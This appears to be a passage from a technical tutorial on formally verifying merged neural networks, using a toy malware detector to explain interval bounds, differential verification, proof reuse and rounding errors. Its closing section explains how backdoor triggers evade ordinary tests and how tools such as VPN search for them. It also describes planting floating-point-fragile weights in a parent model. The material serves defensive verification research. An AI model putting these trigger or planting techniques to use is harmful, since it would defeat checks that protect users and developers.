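Two new parents of the toy detector, C and D, illustrate the result. Both have the base's hidden weights, (1, 1). C has output weights (3, 1) and D has (1, 3), so each scores 4x. Their average has output weights (2, 2) and also scores 4x.

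For a threshold, the merged model's margin is at least the weighted average of the parents' margins, where a parent that fails has a negative margin. On [1, 2], C has a margin of 1 and the base has −1, so averaging them equally should give a margin of at least 0. The merged output weights are (2, 1), so the score is 3x and its lowest value is exactly 3. A parent with a small violation can therefore be acceptable if the others have enough margin to compensate.

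The result fails for conditions that aren't convex, such as "at least one alarm fires". For example, a detector might have two alarms, each of which fires when its score reaches 3. If one parent outputs (4, 0) for some program and the other outputs (0, 4), each raises one alarm, but their average, (2, 2), raises none. A developer can spot the risk in the VNN-LIB query, which describes a counterexample. In this case, the query asserts separately that the first score is below 3 and that the second is too. Whenever a counterexample has to meet several output conditions at once, the developer should check whether the original condition is convex. A query with a single linear inequality on the outputs, or several joined by "or", is always safe.

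Coefficients that don't sum to 1 can also break the result. If a developer copies the shared layers and adds 0.3 times C's output weights to 0.3 times D's, the merged detector scores 2.4x and fails at x = 1. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 for both parents gives 3.2x instead, because it starts from the base. For the last layer, its formula is equivalent to

f_merged(x) = (1 − λ₁ − … − λₙ)f₀(x) + λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₙfₙ(x),

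where f₀ is the base. If the λ's are non-negative and sum to less than 1, the base acts as another parent, and the proof carries over if the base meets the specification too. If they sum to more than 1, the base's coefficient is negative. With λ = 1 for both C and D, the score is 6x. Had the specification also required a score of at most 10, both parents and the base would have met that upper limit, but the merged detector would reach 12 at x = 2.

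Several other choices rule out the result:

- TIES and DARE change individual entries of the task vectors, so the merged last layer may not be a weighted average of the parents' layers.
- Averaging the factors of LoRA adapters adds cross terms, so a developer with adapters on the last layer has to average their full products.
- If the verifier proved the specification on different input regions for different parents, it carries over only to inputs that lie in all of them.
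- If the parents differ in an earlier layer, the ReLUs after it can break the average. Suppose that two parents share the output weights (1, 1) but have hidden weights (4, −4) and (−4, 4). Each scores 4x on [1, 2], and their average scores 0.

Training only the last layer limits what the parent models can learn, but people do train models this way. In one experiment in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) trained the image classifier ResNet18 on a first task and then adjusted only its final layer for later tasks.

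### Proving a whole range of merges

When more than the last layer differs, a developer can still prove a specification for many merges at once. Consider moving gradually from parent A to parent B, with coefficient 1 − t on A and t on B. Both the hidden and the output weights become (2 − 2t, 2t), so the score is

4((1 − t)² + t²)x.

This is lowest at x = 1. It is at least 3 there only if t ≤ 0.146 or t ≥ 0.854, so merges with a small contribution from either parent pass, and those close to an even mix fail. Verifying the merge at t = 0.1 proves nothing about t = 0.12, so someone who wants to tune t later without a new proof each time needs a guarantee for a range of t.

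Interval propagation can provide one if it treats the weights as ranges as well as the inputs. For t between 0 and 0.1:

1. The first hidden weight lies in [1.8, 2] and the second in [0, 0.2]. The output weights have the same ranges.
2. For x in [1, 2], the first hidden unit is at least 1.8 and the second is at least 0.
3. The score is at least 1.8·1.8 + 0·0 = 3.24.

That proves the specification for every merge in the range. The true minimum is 3.28, at t = 0.1. The bound is slightly lower because it treats the weights as independent, which allows the second hidden weight to be 0 while the first is 1.8. No merge of A and B would produce that combination.

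For t between 0 and 0.14 the same method fails, although every merge in that range meets the specification. Cutting the range in two solves the problem:

| Range of t | Interval bound | True minimum | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3.24 | 3.28 | yes |
| 0 to 0.14 | 2.96 | 3.04 | no |
| 0 to 0.11 | 3.17 | 3.22 | yes |
| 0.11 to 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.04 | yes |

When two parents are merged with a single coefficient t, splitting the range of t into intervals is manageable even for a network with a million weights. But if every layer has its own coefficient, the number of combinations of intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers.

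A developer can also prove a specification for all weights near a parent before knowing what the merge will be. For parent A, interval propagation shows that the score is at least 3.02 on [1, 2] if no weight moves by more than 0.23. Merging with B at t = 0.1 moves each weight by 0.2, so the proof covers the merged model. The developer can check this by comparing the merged weights with A's, without running a verifier. The plain average moves each weight by 1, which is far outside the proven range.

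Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed this idea for models that people keep training after deployment. They look for the largest box around the current model's weights in which every setting meets a requirement. If later training takes a weight outside the box, they move it back to the nearest edge. When there are several requirements, they use the overlap of their boxes. Checking a box takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same approach to control policies trained with reinforcement learning, with the box centred on the original policy's weights.

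The mathematics doesn't depend on where the new weights come from, so the box works for merging too. A merged model that lies in the overlap of all its parents' boxes meets all their requirements. But the overlap can easily be empty. A's and B's weights differ by 2 in every position, so boxes that reach only 0.23 in each direction are far from overlapping.

These boxes differ from the proofs in the toy example because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues let the weights vary but test them on a fixed sample of inputs. Their requirement is also an average, such as accuracy on a task, so they get a statistical guarantee about similar data. A security specification needs ranges for both the weights and the inputs at the same time, which makes the bounds looser.

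The largest box may not be the most useful one either. In an experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the search kept finding larger boxes, but the earlier, smaller ones were better for learning the next task. The later ones seemed to gain most of their size from weights that hardly affected the output. Someone planning a merge already knows the other parents' task vectors and can stretch the box in those directions.

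### CROWN with interval weights

Linear bounds can be tighter than intervals for weights, as they are for inputs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends CROWN's linear bounds to networks whose weights are known only to lie in given ranges. To limit what an attacker could achieve by altering training data, the method first computes a range containing every value each weight could reach in training, then bounds the attacker's success over all weights in those ranges. The second step works equally well when the ranges come from a merge.

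CROWN is harder to apply when the weights are intervals. Multiplying a hidden value by a known weight gives a linear formula, but when the weight is also unknown, the product isn't linear, and the verifier has to enclose it between linear bounds, as it does with ReLU. Each enclosure adds some error. Sosnin and colleagues note that finding the exact range is NP-hard in general and that their approximations, though sound, can be considerably looser than the true range.

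Their method gives every weight its own independent range, which ignores that all the weights in a merge depend on the same t. A developer could keep that information by making t an extra input to the network. In the toy detector, the score at x = 1 is then 4 − 8t + 8t². This curve bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangents. The tangent at t = 0.14 slopes downwards, so its minimum on [0, 0.14] is at the right-hand end, where it equals 3.04. This bound proves the property over the range where plain intervals failed. However, the verifier must then handle products of variables in every layer, as it does in a transformer.

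### How much change a margin can absorb

A different approach asks how far the weights must move before an output can change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a bound for classifiers. Let γ be the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score for some input. Let L be a number such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the outputs for that input by at most L·d. If a change Δθ in the weights alters the predicted class, then

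γ ≤ √2·L·‖Δθ‖.

The factor √2 is there because two scores can move towards each other. Turned around, the formula guarantees that any weight change shorter than γ/(√2·L) leaves the class as it was. Moving from parent A to parent B with coefficient t changes the weights by t·‖θ_B − θ_A‖, so the merge is safe for this input if

t < γ / (√2·L·‖θ_B − θ_A‖).

The toy detector has only one score, so the √2 disappears. Suppose only the output weights change. For parent A at x = 1, the hidden values are (2, 0), a vector of length 2, so L = 2. The margin is 1, so the output weights can safely move by up to 1/2. This limit is exact, because changing them from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0) lowers the score to 3, which uses up the margin. Averaging A's output weights with B's moves them from (2, 0) to (1, 1), a distance of 1.41, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

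This calculation covers only one input. At x = 2 the margin is 5 and L is 4, so the weights could move by 1.25. A guarantee for the whole region has to use the smallest of these distances, which for parent A occurs at x = 1. In a larger network, the developer would need a verifier to bound the margin and L over the region.

Evans and Tanner also give an exact formula for the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output. In a five-layer test network, the smallest change that switched one input's class ranged from 0.42 in the first layer to 0.10 in the fourth. They searched for smaller changes by training one layer at a time, but every change that switched the class was at least as large as the formula predicted. The formula assumes that the layers after the changed one can be inverted near the input. ReLU layers often can't be inverted because they turn every negative number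 into zero. The formula then gives a change that works but may not be the smallest, so it can't serve as a safety guarantee.

The usefulness of all these bounds depends on how quickly they loosen with depth. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) shows why they loosen. If no weight in the last layer changes by more than ε, the gap between two classes changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the hidden values. If the change is in an earlier layer, each hidden layer that follows multiplies the bound by the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one of its units.

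Such factors compound quickly. Take layers of 100 units in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to 10, so five such layers multiply the bound by 100,000. If the signs are random, a typical change keeps roughly the same size through each layer, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The bound therefore overstates the growth of a typical change by a factor of nearly 100,000. With the same random signs, each layer's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, is about 2, which gives a factor of about 32 over five layers.

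Evans and Tanner found that their bound was tighter than this worst case suggests. In a ten-layer network, it stayed fairly close to the smallest changes they found by training and followed the same trend from layer to layer. But this network was linear, so they could multiply the later layers together and take the norm of the result, which lets weights in different layers cancel. This method isn't generally available when there are ReLUs between the layers. For larger networks, they estimated L rather than proving a value for it, so those results aren't guarantees.

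Some of the growth is real, so no better method would remove it. In the toy detector, moving 10% of the way from A to B lowers the score by 18%. In the eight-layer version described earlier, the same step lowers it by 57%, from 256x to about 110x.

The boxes used by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have the same limit. Interval bounds loosen with depth and width, so weights in the early layers can hardly change before the bound becomes useless, and in a deep enough network those layers are effectively frozen. Interval and margin bounds are therefore most useful for small networks, for merges that stay close to one parent, and for parents that differ only in their last few layers. If every layer of a deep network changes substantially, it is better to run a verifier on the finished merge, because the weights are then fixed and the verifier only has to account for variation in the inputs.

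## Verifying the merged model and comparing it with its parents

After the merge, the developer can verify the new model from scratch or reuse the work behind a parent's proof. They can also bound how far the merged model's outputs differ from a parent's and check that the parent's margin is larger than that bound.

For a small component, verifying the merged model from scratch should usually come first. If parents A and B of the toy detector are merged with a coefficient of 0.9 on A and t = 0.1 on B, both the hidden and the output weights become (1.8, 0.2). On [1, 2] the hidden units are at least 1.8 and 0.2, so interval propagation shows that the score is at least 1.8·1.8 + 0.2·0.2 = 3.28, which proves the specification without any information about A or B. The parents are useful when their proofs took hours, or when the developer wants to try many merge coefficients or find out what the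 merge changed.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Comparing two networks by bounding each one's output separately and subtracting the ranges loses accuracy, because it compares one network at one input with the other at a different input. On [1, 2], parent A scores between 4 and 8 and the merged model between 3.28 and 6.56, so subtracting the ranges puts A's score minus the merged score between 4 − 6.56 = −2.56 and 8 − 3.28 = 4.72. The true difference is 0.72x, which ranges only from 0.72 to 1.44.

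*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced differential verification, which follows the difference itself through the layers. Let h be the values entering a layer of the parent, h′ the values entering the same layer of the merged model, and δ = h − h′. If the layer's weights are W in the parent and W′ in the merged model, the difference after multiplying is

Wh − W′h′ = (W − W′)h + W′δ,

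plus any difference in the biases. The first term is small when the weights are similar, and the second carries forward the difference from earlier layers. ReLU never enlarges a difference. It leaves δ unchanged if both inputs are positive, turns it into zero if both are negative, and otherwise gives something between zero and δ.

For A and the merged model, the hidden units differ by 0.2x and −0.2x. The output layer then gives

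0.2·2x + 1.8·0.2x − 0.2·0.2x = 0.72x,

which is exact. With plain intervals in place of formulas in x, the same calculation gives a range of 0.68 to 1.48, which is still close. The comparison with parent B gives a different picture, even though B computes the same function as A.

| Method | Parent A minus merged model | Parent B minus merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract separate ranges | −2.56 to 4.72 | −2.56 to 4.72 |
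| Follow the difference with intervals | 0.68 to 1.48 | −2.52 to 4.68 |
| Follow the difference with linear formulas | 0.72 to 1.44 | 0.72 to 1.44 |

B's weights are far from the merged model's, so tracking the difference between the two models with intervals gives bounds hardly better than subtracting their output ranges. Linear formulas are exact here only because every unit is stable on [1, 2]. A developer should therefore compare the merged model with the parent whose weights are closest to its own.

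*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes how ReluDiff and its successor, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), handle ReLU. ReluDiff falls back on plain ranges when it can't tell which case applies, whereas NeuroDiff bounds the difference above and below with straight lines, which is more precise. If the result is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region. It chooses which input to split by comparing the gradients of the two networks, because an input that affects both networks equally contributes little to their difference.

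Both tools require networks with identical structure. A merged model normally has the same structure as its parents, so this requirement limits merging less than pruning, which removes units.

Mo and Xiang (2024), in *Maximum output discrepancy computation for convolutional neural network compression*, extend the comparison to convolutional networks. They stack the two networks side by side, feed both the same set of images and add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other. They call the stacked pair a "merged neural network", although the method does not combine the networks' weights. Each image in the set is a central image plus adjustable multiples of other images. Both networks share the same multipliers, so the subtraction compares their outputs for the same image. Mo and Xiang applied the method to the image classifier VGG16 and a quantised version of it, which stores weights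 at lower precision.

### Transferring a parent's margin

A bound on the difference between a parent's score and the merged model's can extend the parent's proof to the merged model. Suppose parent A's margin is at least m everywhere in a region, and the merged model's score is never more than d below A's there. Then the merged model meets the specification in that region whenever d ≤ m.

For the merge at t = 0.1, this rule is inconclusive on [1, 2]. The merged score can be 1.44 below A's, and A's smallest margin is 1. But the two worst cases occur at different inputs. A's margin is smallest at x = 1, where the merged score is only 0.72 lower, and the difference is largest at x = 2, where A's margin is 5. Splitting the region at 1.3 settles the question:

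| Part of the region | Largest drop from A's score | A's smallest margin | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.44 | 1 | no |
| 1 to 1.3 | 0.94 | 1 | yes |
| 1.3 to 2 | 1.44 | 2.2 | yes |

Any split between about 1.12 and 1.38 would also work. The looser interval bounds on the difference are also good enough, since they give 0.95 on the left part and 1.47 on the right.

Splitting the input region into smaller pieces can't prove a false specification. At x = 1, the plain average of A and B scores 2 below A, but A's margin is only 1, so the specification fails there however small the piece is. As the pieces get smaller, the rule approaches a direct check that the merged score is at least 3, so margin transfer saves work only if a few pieces are enough.

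The main advantage of bounding the difference is that the developer can reuse the bound for every specification with the same input region. For example, if a second specification required a score of at most 10, the merged model would meet it, because A's highest score is 8 and the merged model always scores lower than A.

A classifier's margin is the gap between two scores, so a change of up to d in each score can shrink the margin by up to 2d. Bounding the change in the margin directly is better, because the two scores may change in the same direction.

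### Does the merged model get right everything its parent did?

Sometimes the parent has no proof to transfer, for example because it fails on part of the region or the verifier ran out of time. The developer can still ask whether the merge introduced new mistakes. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2025) formalises this question. One network implies another on a region if the second makes the correct decision at every input where the first does.

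Suppose every program with x between 0.5 and 2 is malicious. Parent A scores 4x and detects programs with x of at least 0.75, while the merged model scores 3.28x and detects those with x of at least about 0.915. At x = 0.8 only A is right, so A being right about a program does not imply that the merged model is right. The reverse implication holds because A detects every program the merged model does. On [1, 2] the implication holds in both directions.

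To prove that the parent implies the merged model, Baninajjar and colleagues find a lower bound on

(merged model's gap) − (parent's gap)

over all inputs in the region, where the gap is the correct class's score minus another class's. If this is never negative for any other class, the implication holds. That condition is stricter than necessary because it requires the gap not to shrink at all. On [1, 2] it fails for the toy merge, whose score drops by up to 1.44 without causing a mistake. Baninajjar and colleagues point out that one can instead minimise the merged model's gap over only those inputs that the parent gets right. In the toy detector, with the threshold of 3 in place of a second class, that minimum is 0.28 on [1, 2]. On [0.5, 2] it is −0.54, at x = 0.75.

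Their experiments also show how much analysing two networks together tightens the bounds. They bounded the change in the gap between original image classifiers and their quantised versions. For handwritten digits with each pixel allowed to change by 0.001, joint analysis gave a range 98.7% narrower than separate analyses did. With changes of 0.01, the range was 87.2% narrower. For distilled networks, which learn to imitate an original and needn't have similar weights, it was only about a third narrower. On a laptop, analysing pruned and quantised networks took 15 to 18 seconds per digit and 33 to 44 seconds per colour image.

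Verifying two networks separately can miss differences between them. Baninajjar and colleagues compared two digit classifiers trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Verified separately, both were correct on 100% of the regions when pixels could change by 0.001. Yet the researchers could prove that the more strongly trained network's gap was at least as large as the other's for only 42% of the images, and that the other's was at least as large for 20%. Separate verification showed the difference when pixels could change by 0.04, with 87% of regions verified for one network and 29% for the other. A merged model that passes the same specifications as its parent may likewise have a much smaller gap.

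### Reusing the parent's proof

A parent's branch-and-bound proof contains information that the final verdict doesn't, such as which splits were needed. Section 4's example network, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), illustrates this. To prove that g(x) ≥ 0 on [−2, 1], the verifier failed on the whole region, split on the second unit and then proved both cases. Suppose a merge changes the network to

g′(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 0.9·ReLU(x).

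A verifier that starts from scratch fails on the whole region again before it finds the split, whereas one that starts from the old split checks the two cases immediately. If x ≥ 0, then g′(x) = 1 + 0.1x, and if x ≤ 0, then g′(x) = ReLU(x + 1), so g′(x) is never negative.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built this idea into a tool called IVAN. It works in four steps:

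1. Verify the original network and save the tree of splits.
2. Measure how much each split improved the bound, taking the worse of its two branches.
3. Remove splits that helped little, and give the others priority in later choices.
4. Verify the changed network from the shortened tree, adding splits where necessary.

In the researchers' small worked example, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound calculations and four splits. Reusing the whole tree takes five calculations and reusing the shortened tree takes three, with no new splits in either case. Because IVAN recalculates every bound with the new weights, reusing an unsuitable tree can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

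Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers after quantising their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and after randomly changing every weight. A speed-up below 1 in the table means reusing the proof was slower than starting from scratch.

| Network | Hidden units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
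| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Colour images, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Colour images, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Colour images, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN's speedup was largest on hard specifications. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 by reducing the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Easy specifications became slightly slower, but this hardly matters because 83 of them took only 16 seconds altogether. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden units, IVAN cut the total time by a factor of 9.5 for 16-bit quantisation and 3.1 for 8-bit quantisation.

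If only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues can guarantee in advance that the old tree will work. For a single score, the change in the output weights must be no longer than the proven margin divided by the greatest length of the hidden values. For parent A on [1, 2], this limit is 1/4 = 0.25. A's output weights can safely move by 0.5 (see the previous section), so the guarantee covers only half of the safe distance. It falls short because it combines the smallest margin, at x = 1, with the largest hidden values, at x = 2, the same mismatch that made margin transfer inconclusive. Changing only the output weights to (1.8, 0.2) moves them by 0.28, which is slightly outside the guarantee but well within the safe distance.

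### Reusing contradictions

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses a different part of the proof. In any counterexample, each hidden unit is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. When the verifier rules out a combination of these states, it looks for the smallest part of the combination that is impossible by itself. For g, a negative score is impossible whenever the second unit is inactive, so in that case the verifier doesn't have to examine the first unit's two states separately.

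These contradictions, called minimal unsat cores, depend on the weights, so MUC-G4 checks each one again on the changed network. If a core still holds, the tool discards every combination that contains it. If not, it searches that part of the network's behaviour again. Both of g's cores, one for each state of the second unit, still hold for g′. If the weight of −0.9 were −2.5, the score at x = 1 would be −0.5 and the core for the active state would fail.

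After quantising ACAS Xu networks, Li and Li found that 17.4% of the proofs kept all their cores and another 76.8% kept at least 95% of them. Pruning disrupted the proofs more. When they removed 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers, 47.2% of the proofs kept at least 80% of their cores, but 16.7% kept less than 20%. Reuse made verification 14.1 times faster on average for the quantised networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones, though in three cases on the pruned networks it was much slower than a fresh search.

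Those speed-ups are larger than IVAN's, but the baselines differ. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a plain solver that they wrote themselves, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may not be satisfactory. Their digit classifiers had only 20 to 200 hidden units. The results don't show that MUC-G4 would be faster than running a leading verifier such as α,β-CROWN from scratch.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that a verifier can reuse contradictions from an earlier query without checking them again if the network stays the same and the later query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside those of the earlier one. Their method made sequences of such queries up to 1.9 times as fast. It can't carry contradictions from a parent to the merged model, but it can help with repeated checks of the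 merged model. To find the margin, for instance, the developer should start with a high threshold and lower it. Every score below 3 is also below 3.5, so a combination of states that can't produce a score below 3.5 can't produce one below 3 either.

### Similarity on most inputs

Bounding the difference at every input can be too strict. Li and colleagues instead certify that two networks differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of an input region. Their tool, SimCert, first uses differential verification to bound the difference from below and above with two linear formulas. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the probability that the difference exceeds ε.

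Earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also considers the variance and so gives a tighter bound when two networks rarely differ much. Suppose the difference averages 0, never exceeds 0.5 in either direction and has a standard deviation of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it reaches 0.3 at 84%, while Bernstein's lowers the bound to 42%.

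Li and colleagues used SimCert to compare image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 units before and after pruning, letting 30 randomly selected pixels vary. With 1% of the network pruned, NeuroDiff could certify similarity at every input when the pixels changed by up to 0.460. SimCert raised this limit to 0.500 by requiring similarity on only 99.99% of inputs. Across four levels of pruning, SimCert's limit was 9% to 20% higher than NeuroDiff's.

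The remaining 0.01% matters for security because an attacker can target it, as with the narrow failing stretch in the first section. SimCert's guarantee is better suited to random faults, such as sensor noise, or to choosing which of several merges to verify fully.

### From compressed networks to merged ones

The published tests of IVAN, MUC-G4, SimCert and local implication used networks that researchers had quantised, pruned, distilled, trained against attacks or changed at random. None used a model merged from two parents. We are therefore inferring that these methods will help with merges.

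The inference holds for correctness, because the methods check the new weights and their proofs don't depend on whether those weights came from rounding or averaging. The time savings are less certain. Quantisation moves each weight to a nearby value, whereas an even merge moves it halfway to the other parent's value. Even at t = 0.1, the toy merge reduces A's active weights by 10% and turns its zeros into 0.2. When every weight changed by 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh run on four of its five image networks. However, Ugare and colleagues note that even a random 2% change to every weight alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does, so parents that stay close to their base may be good candidates for these methods.

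Before relying on reusing work from the parents' verification, a developer can compare the merged weights with each parent's, layer by layer, then verify a few hard specifications with and without that reuse and keep whichever method is faster.

### Verifying the file that people will run

Before releasing a merged model, developers often store its weights in fewer digits to save memory, which produces a new network. Suppose a developer merges A and B at t = 0.14, which gives weights of 1.72 and 0.28. The score is 3.04x, so the specification holds. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 1.7 and 0.3, which lowers the score to 2.98x, and the specification fails at x = 1. Rounding doesn't change the parents' weights of 2 and 0, so verifying rounded versions of the parents would not have revealed the problem.

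Rounding is sometimes harmless. At t = 0.1, storing the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, lowers the score from 3.28x to about 3.27x. On [1, 2] the drop is at most 0.023, far less than the margin of 0.28. Differential verification between the merged file and its rounded version could establish this bound. Researchers have tested the method on quantised networks, so its use here has direct experimental support.

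Quantising a trained network can correct some of its decisions and introduce errors in others. Baninajjar and colleagues tried to prove that the original network was right whenever the quantised one was, and also the reverse. They proved the first more often on handwritten digits and on recordings of epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, and the second more often on colour images with 8-bit weights. A proof may fail simply because the bounds are too loose, so these counts don't measure how many mistakes quantisation caused. They are still consistent with Li and Li's results, in which fewer than a fifth of the ACAS Xu proofs worked unchanged after quantisation.

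Even an unchanged file can break its proof through hardware rounding, the weakness that *No Soundness in the Real World* exploited. Consider a detector that computes

f(x) = ReLU(4x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic this equals 4x, so a verifier can prove that the score is at least 4 on [1, 2]. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. At x = 1 the hardware rounds 100,000,004 to 100,000,000, so the score is 0. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker could plant them in a parent model.

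The developer should finish all merging, rounding and format conversion before verifying the resulting file. If the verifier can only handle exact arithmetic, the property must hold by a margin larger than a separately proven bound on the rounding error. Running known difficult inputs on the actual hardware may catch mistakes but can't replace that bound.

### What to do with each verdict

If the verdict is "proven", the developer should record the margin and the hash of the verified file, as for the parents. The merged model must also pass every specification it inherits from any parent, because a proof that it still meets A's specification doesn't show that it has kept the property B contributed. If the developer later changes a coefficient, fine-tunes the model or compresses it, the next proof can start from the recorded margin and splits.

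If the verdict is "violated", the developer should run the counterexample on the deployed file and on each parent. If a parent fails too, its earlier proof may have covered a different region or come from a faulty verifier. If all parents pass, the merge caused the failure.

Changing the coefficients is usually the easiest fix. The plain average of A and B fails at x = 1. Merges at t = 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score 2.32, 2.72 and 3.28 on that input, so only the merge at t = 0.1 is worth sending to the verifier. Trying many coefficients and keeping the best doesn't weaken a proof, although it would inflate a test score. Each attempt does give a faulty verifier another chance to be wrong, so the developer should check the chosen model with a second tool.

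With three or more parents, the developer can leave out one at a time and run the counterexample on each new merge. This shows which parent's removal corrects the output for that input, though the new merge still needs a proof for the whole region. If the coefficients must sum to 1, leaving out one parent also increases the influence of the others, which can make the merge violate a different specification.

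Retraining is another option. For example, raising the plain average's output weights from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.6) would give a score of 3.2x and repair the detector. Training only on the counterexample may fix that input but not nearby ones, so the training should penalise low bounds over the whole region. Afterwards the developer has to verify every specification again, including those that passed before. Proof reuse may work well because a short repair changes the weights less than the merge did. MUC-G4 starts re-verification in the branch where it found the previous counterexample.

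The developer shouldn't count an "unknown" verdict as a pass, and should check the parent's record first. If the parent passed in two seconds and the merged model timed out after an hour, the merge has made verification harder, and a coefficient closer to that parent may help. The developer can also split the region, transfer the parent's margin where possible, and search longer for a counterexample in the parts that remain unresolved.

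A partial proof can still be useful if ordinary code can recognise the inputs it covers. The plain average of A and B meets the specification for x from 1.5 to 2. A program could use the merged detector for those inputs and send all others to parent A, which requires keeping both networks in memory. If the developer can't divide the inputs this way and the component is the only thing that stops an attack, they should keep the verified parent in service and leave that component out of the merge.

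## Checking for backdoors before and after the merge

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small white square in an image or an odd word in a prompt. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Verifying the specifications in earlier sections reveals a backdoor only if their input regions include the trigger.

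To see this in the toy detector, give it a second input, s, between 0 and 1, which might be a header field that has nothing to do with whether a program is malicious. A backdoored version scores

f(x, s) = 4x − 10·ReLU(10s − 9).

When s is at most 0.9, the last term is zero and the score is 4x. At s = 1 the term subtracts 10, so every program with x in [1, 2] scores −2 or less and passes as harmless. A verifier that keeps s at 0 will prove the specification and miss the backdoor, but it will find the backdoor if s can vary from 0 to 1. So a developer who can prove an ordinary specification over a region that includes every possible trigger doesn't need a separate backdoor check.

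A proof that no change to any input can fool a network often fails, because attackers can usually find a change that works on some input. The weaker claim that no single trigger works on nearly all inputs may still be true.

### Stating "no backdoor" as a formal claim

Write p(x) for the input x after an attacker has added the trigger p. For a set T of test inputs, the claim in its simplest form is

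for every trigger p in P and every label y, some x in T has f(p(x)) ≠ y.

P is the set of triggers that the claim covers. Because real backdoors sometimes fail, *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) allows up to k misses, so "no backdoor" means that every trigger misses its target label on more than k of the inputs. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) instead sets a success rate θ, such as 90%, and checks whether any trigger reaches it. Either way, T should exclude inputs that already have the label y, since they would count as successes for a trigger that does nothing.

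The absence of a backdoor is harder to verify than local robustness, which concerns one input at a time. A counterexample is a trigger that works on many inputs, so the verifier has to check those inputs together. For example, a one-pixel trigger might fool a network on one image when the pixel's brightness is between 0 and 0.4, and on another when it is between 0.6 and 1. Each image then has a counterexample, but no single brightness fools the network on both. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query could express the shared trigger by declaring a copy of the network for each image and giving all the copies the same trigger pixel, so the verifier would have to handle 100 copies for 100 images.

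The problem becomes even harder if the attacker can choose a different trigger for each input. Pham and Sun point out that it then includes local robustness as a special case, and they leave such triggers out in general.

The developer first has to specify the kind and size of trigger. The claim is false for any useful classifier if size is unlimited, because the "trigger" could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class. The kind of trigger determines how much the verifier has to search. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in 676 positions, but there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose nine pixels from anywhere in the image. In text, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. *Lethe* (2025) also describes language-model backdoors that need several triggers at once, or that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. A proof about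 short phrases would not cover a backdoor that responds to a topic.

### Verifying the absence of poisoning

Sun and colleagues turned the claim into questions for existing verifiers. Their tool, VPN, looks for a square patch that has the same position and pixel values on every image:

1. Take one image from T, one position for the patch and one target label.
2. Ask the verifier whether any pixel values in the patch make the network give the image that label.
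3. If it finds some, try the same patch on the other images. If it misses on at most k of them, report it as a trigger.
4. Otherwise, exclude those pixel values and ask again.
5. If no position and label produce a trigger, count the image as resistant. Once k + 1 images are resistant, report that the network is free of poisoning.

The last step is valid because a trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1. But step 4 excludes only one combination of pixel values at a time, so the search needs a time limit. When time runs out, the published algorithm proceeds as if no trigger existed, so a clean result reached that way would not prove that there is no trigger.

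The researchers first tested VPN on two poisoned networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with ten layers of 10 or 20 units. They used 16 images and set k to 15, so the search stopped at the first patch that fooled the network on at least one image. Even so, each patch caused the network where VPN had found it to assign the attacker's label to between 94.7% and 96.7% of images.

The verifiers could not handle larger networks, so Sun and colleagues trained small networks on the same poisoned data and tested the triggers found in them on the large ones. On two convolutional digit classifiers, with about 75,000 and 746,000 parameters, the triggers worked on 39.9% to 81.1% of images. For traffic signs, VPN took 85 minutes to find a trigger in a network with about 140,000 parameters. The trigger fooled that network on just over 30% of images and a larger one on 60%. The researchers had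 the training data in these experiments, but someone merging other people's models often does not.

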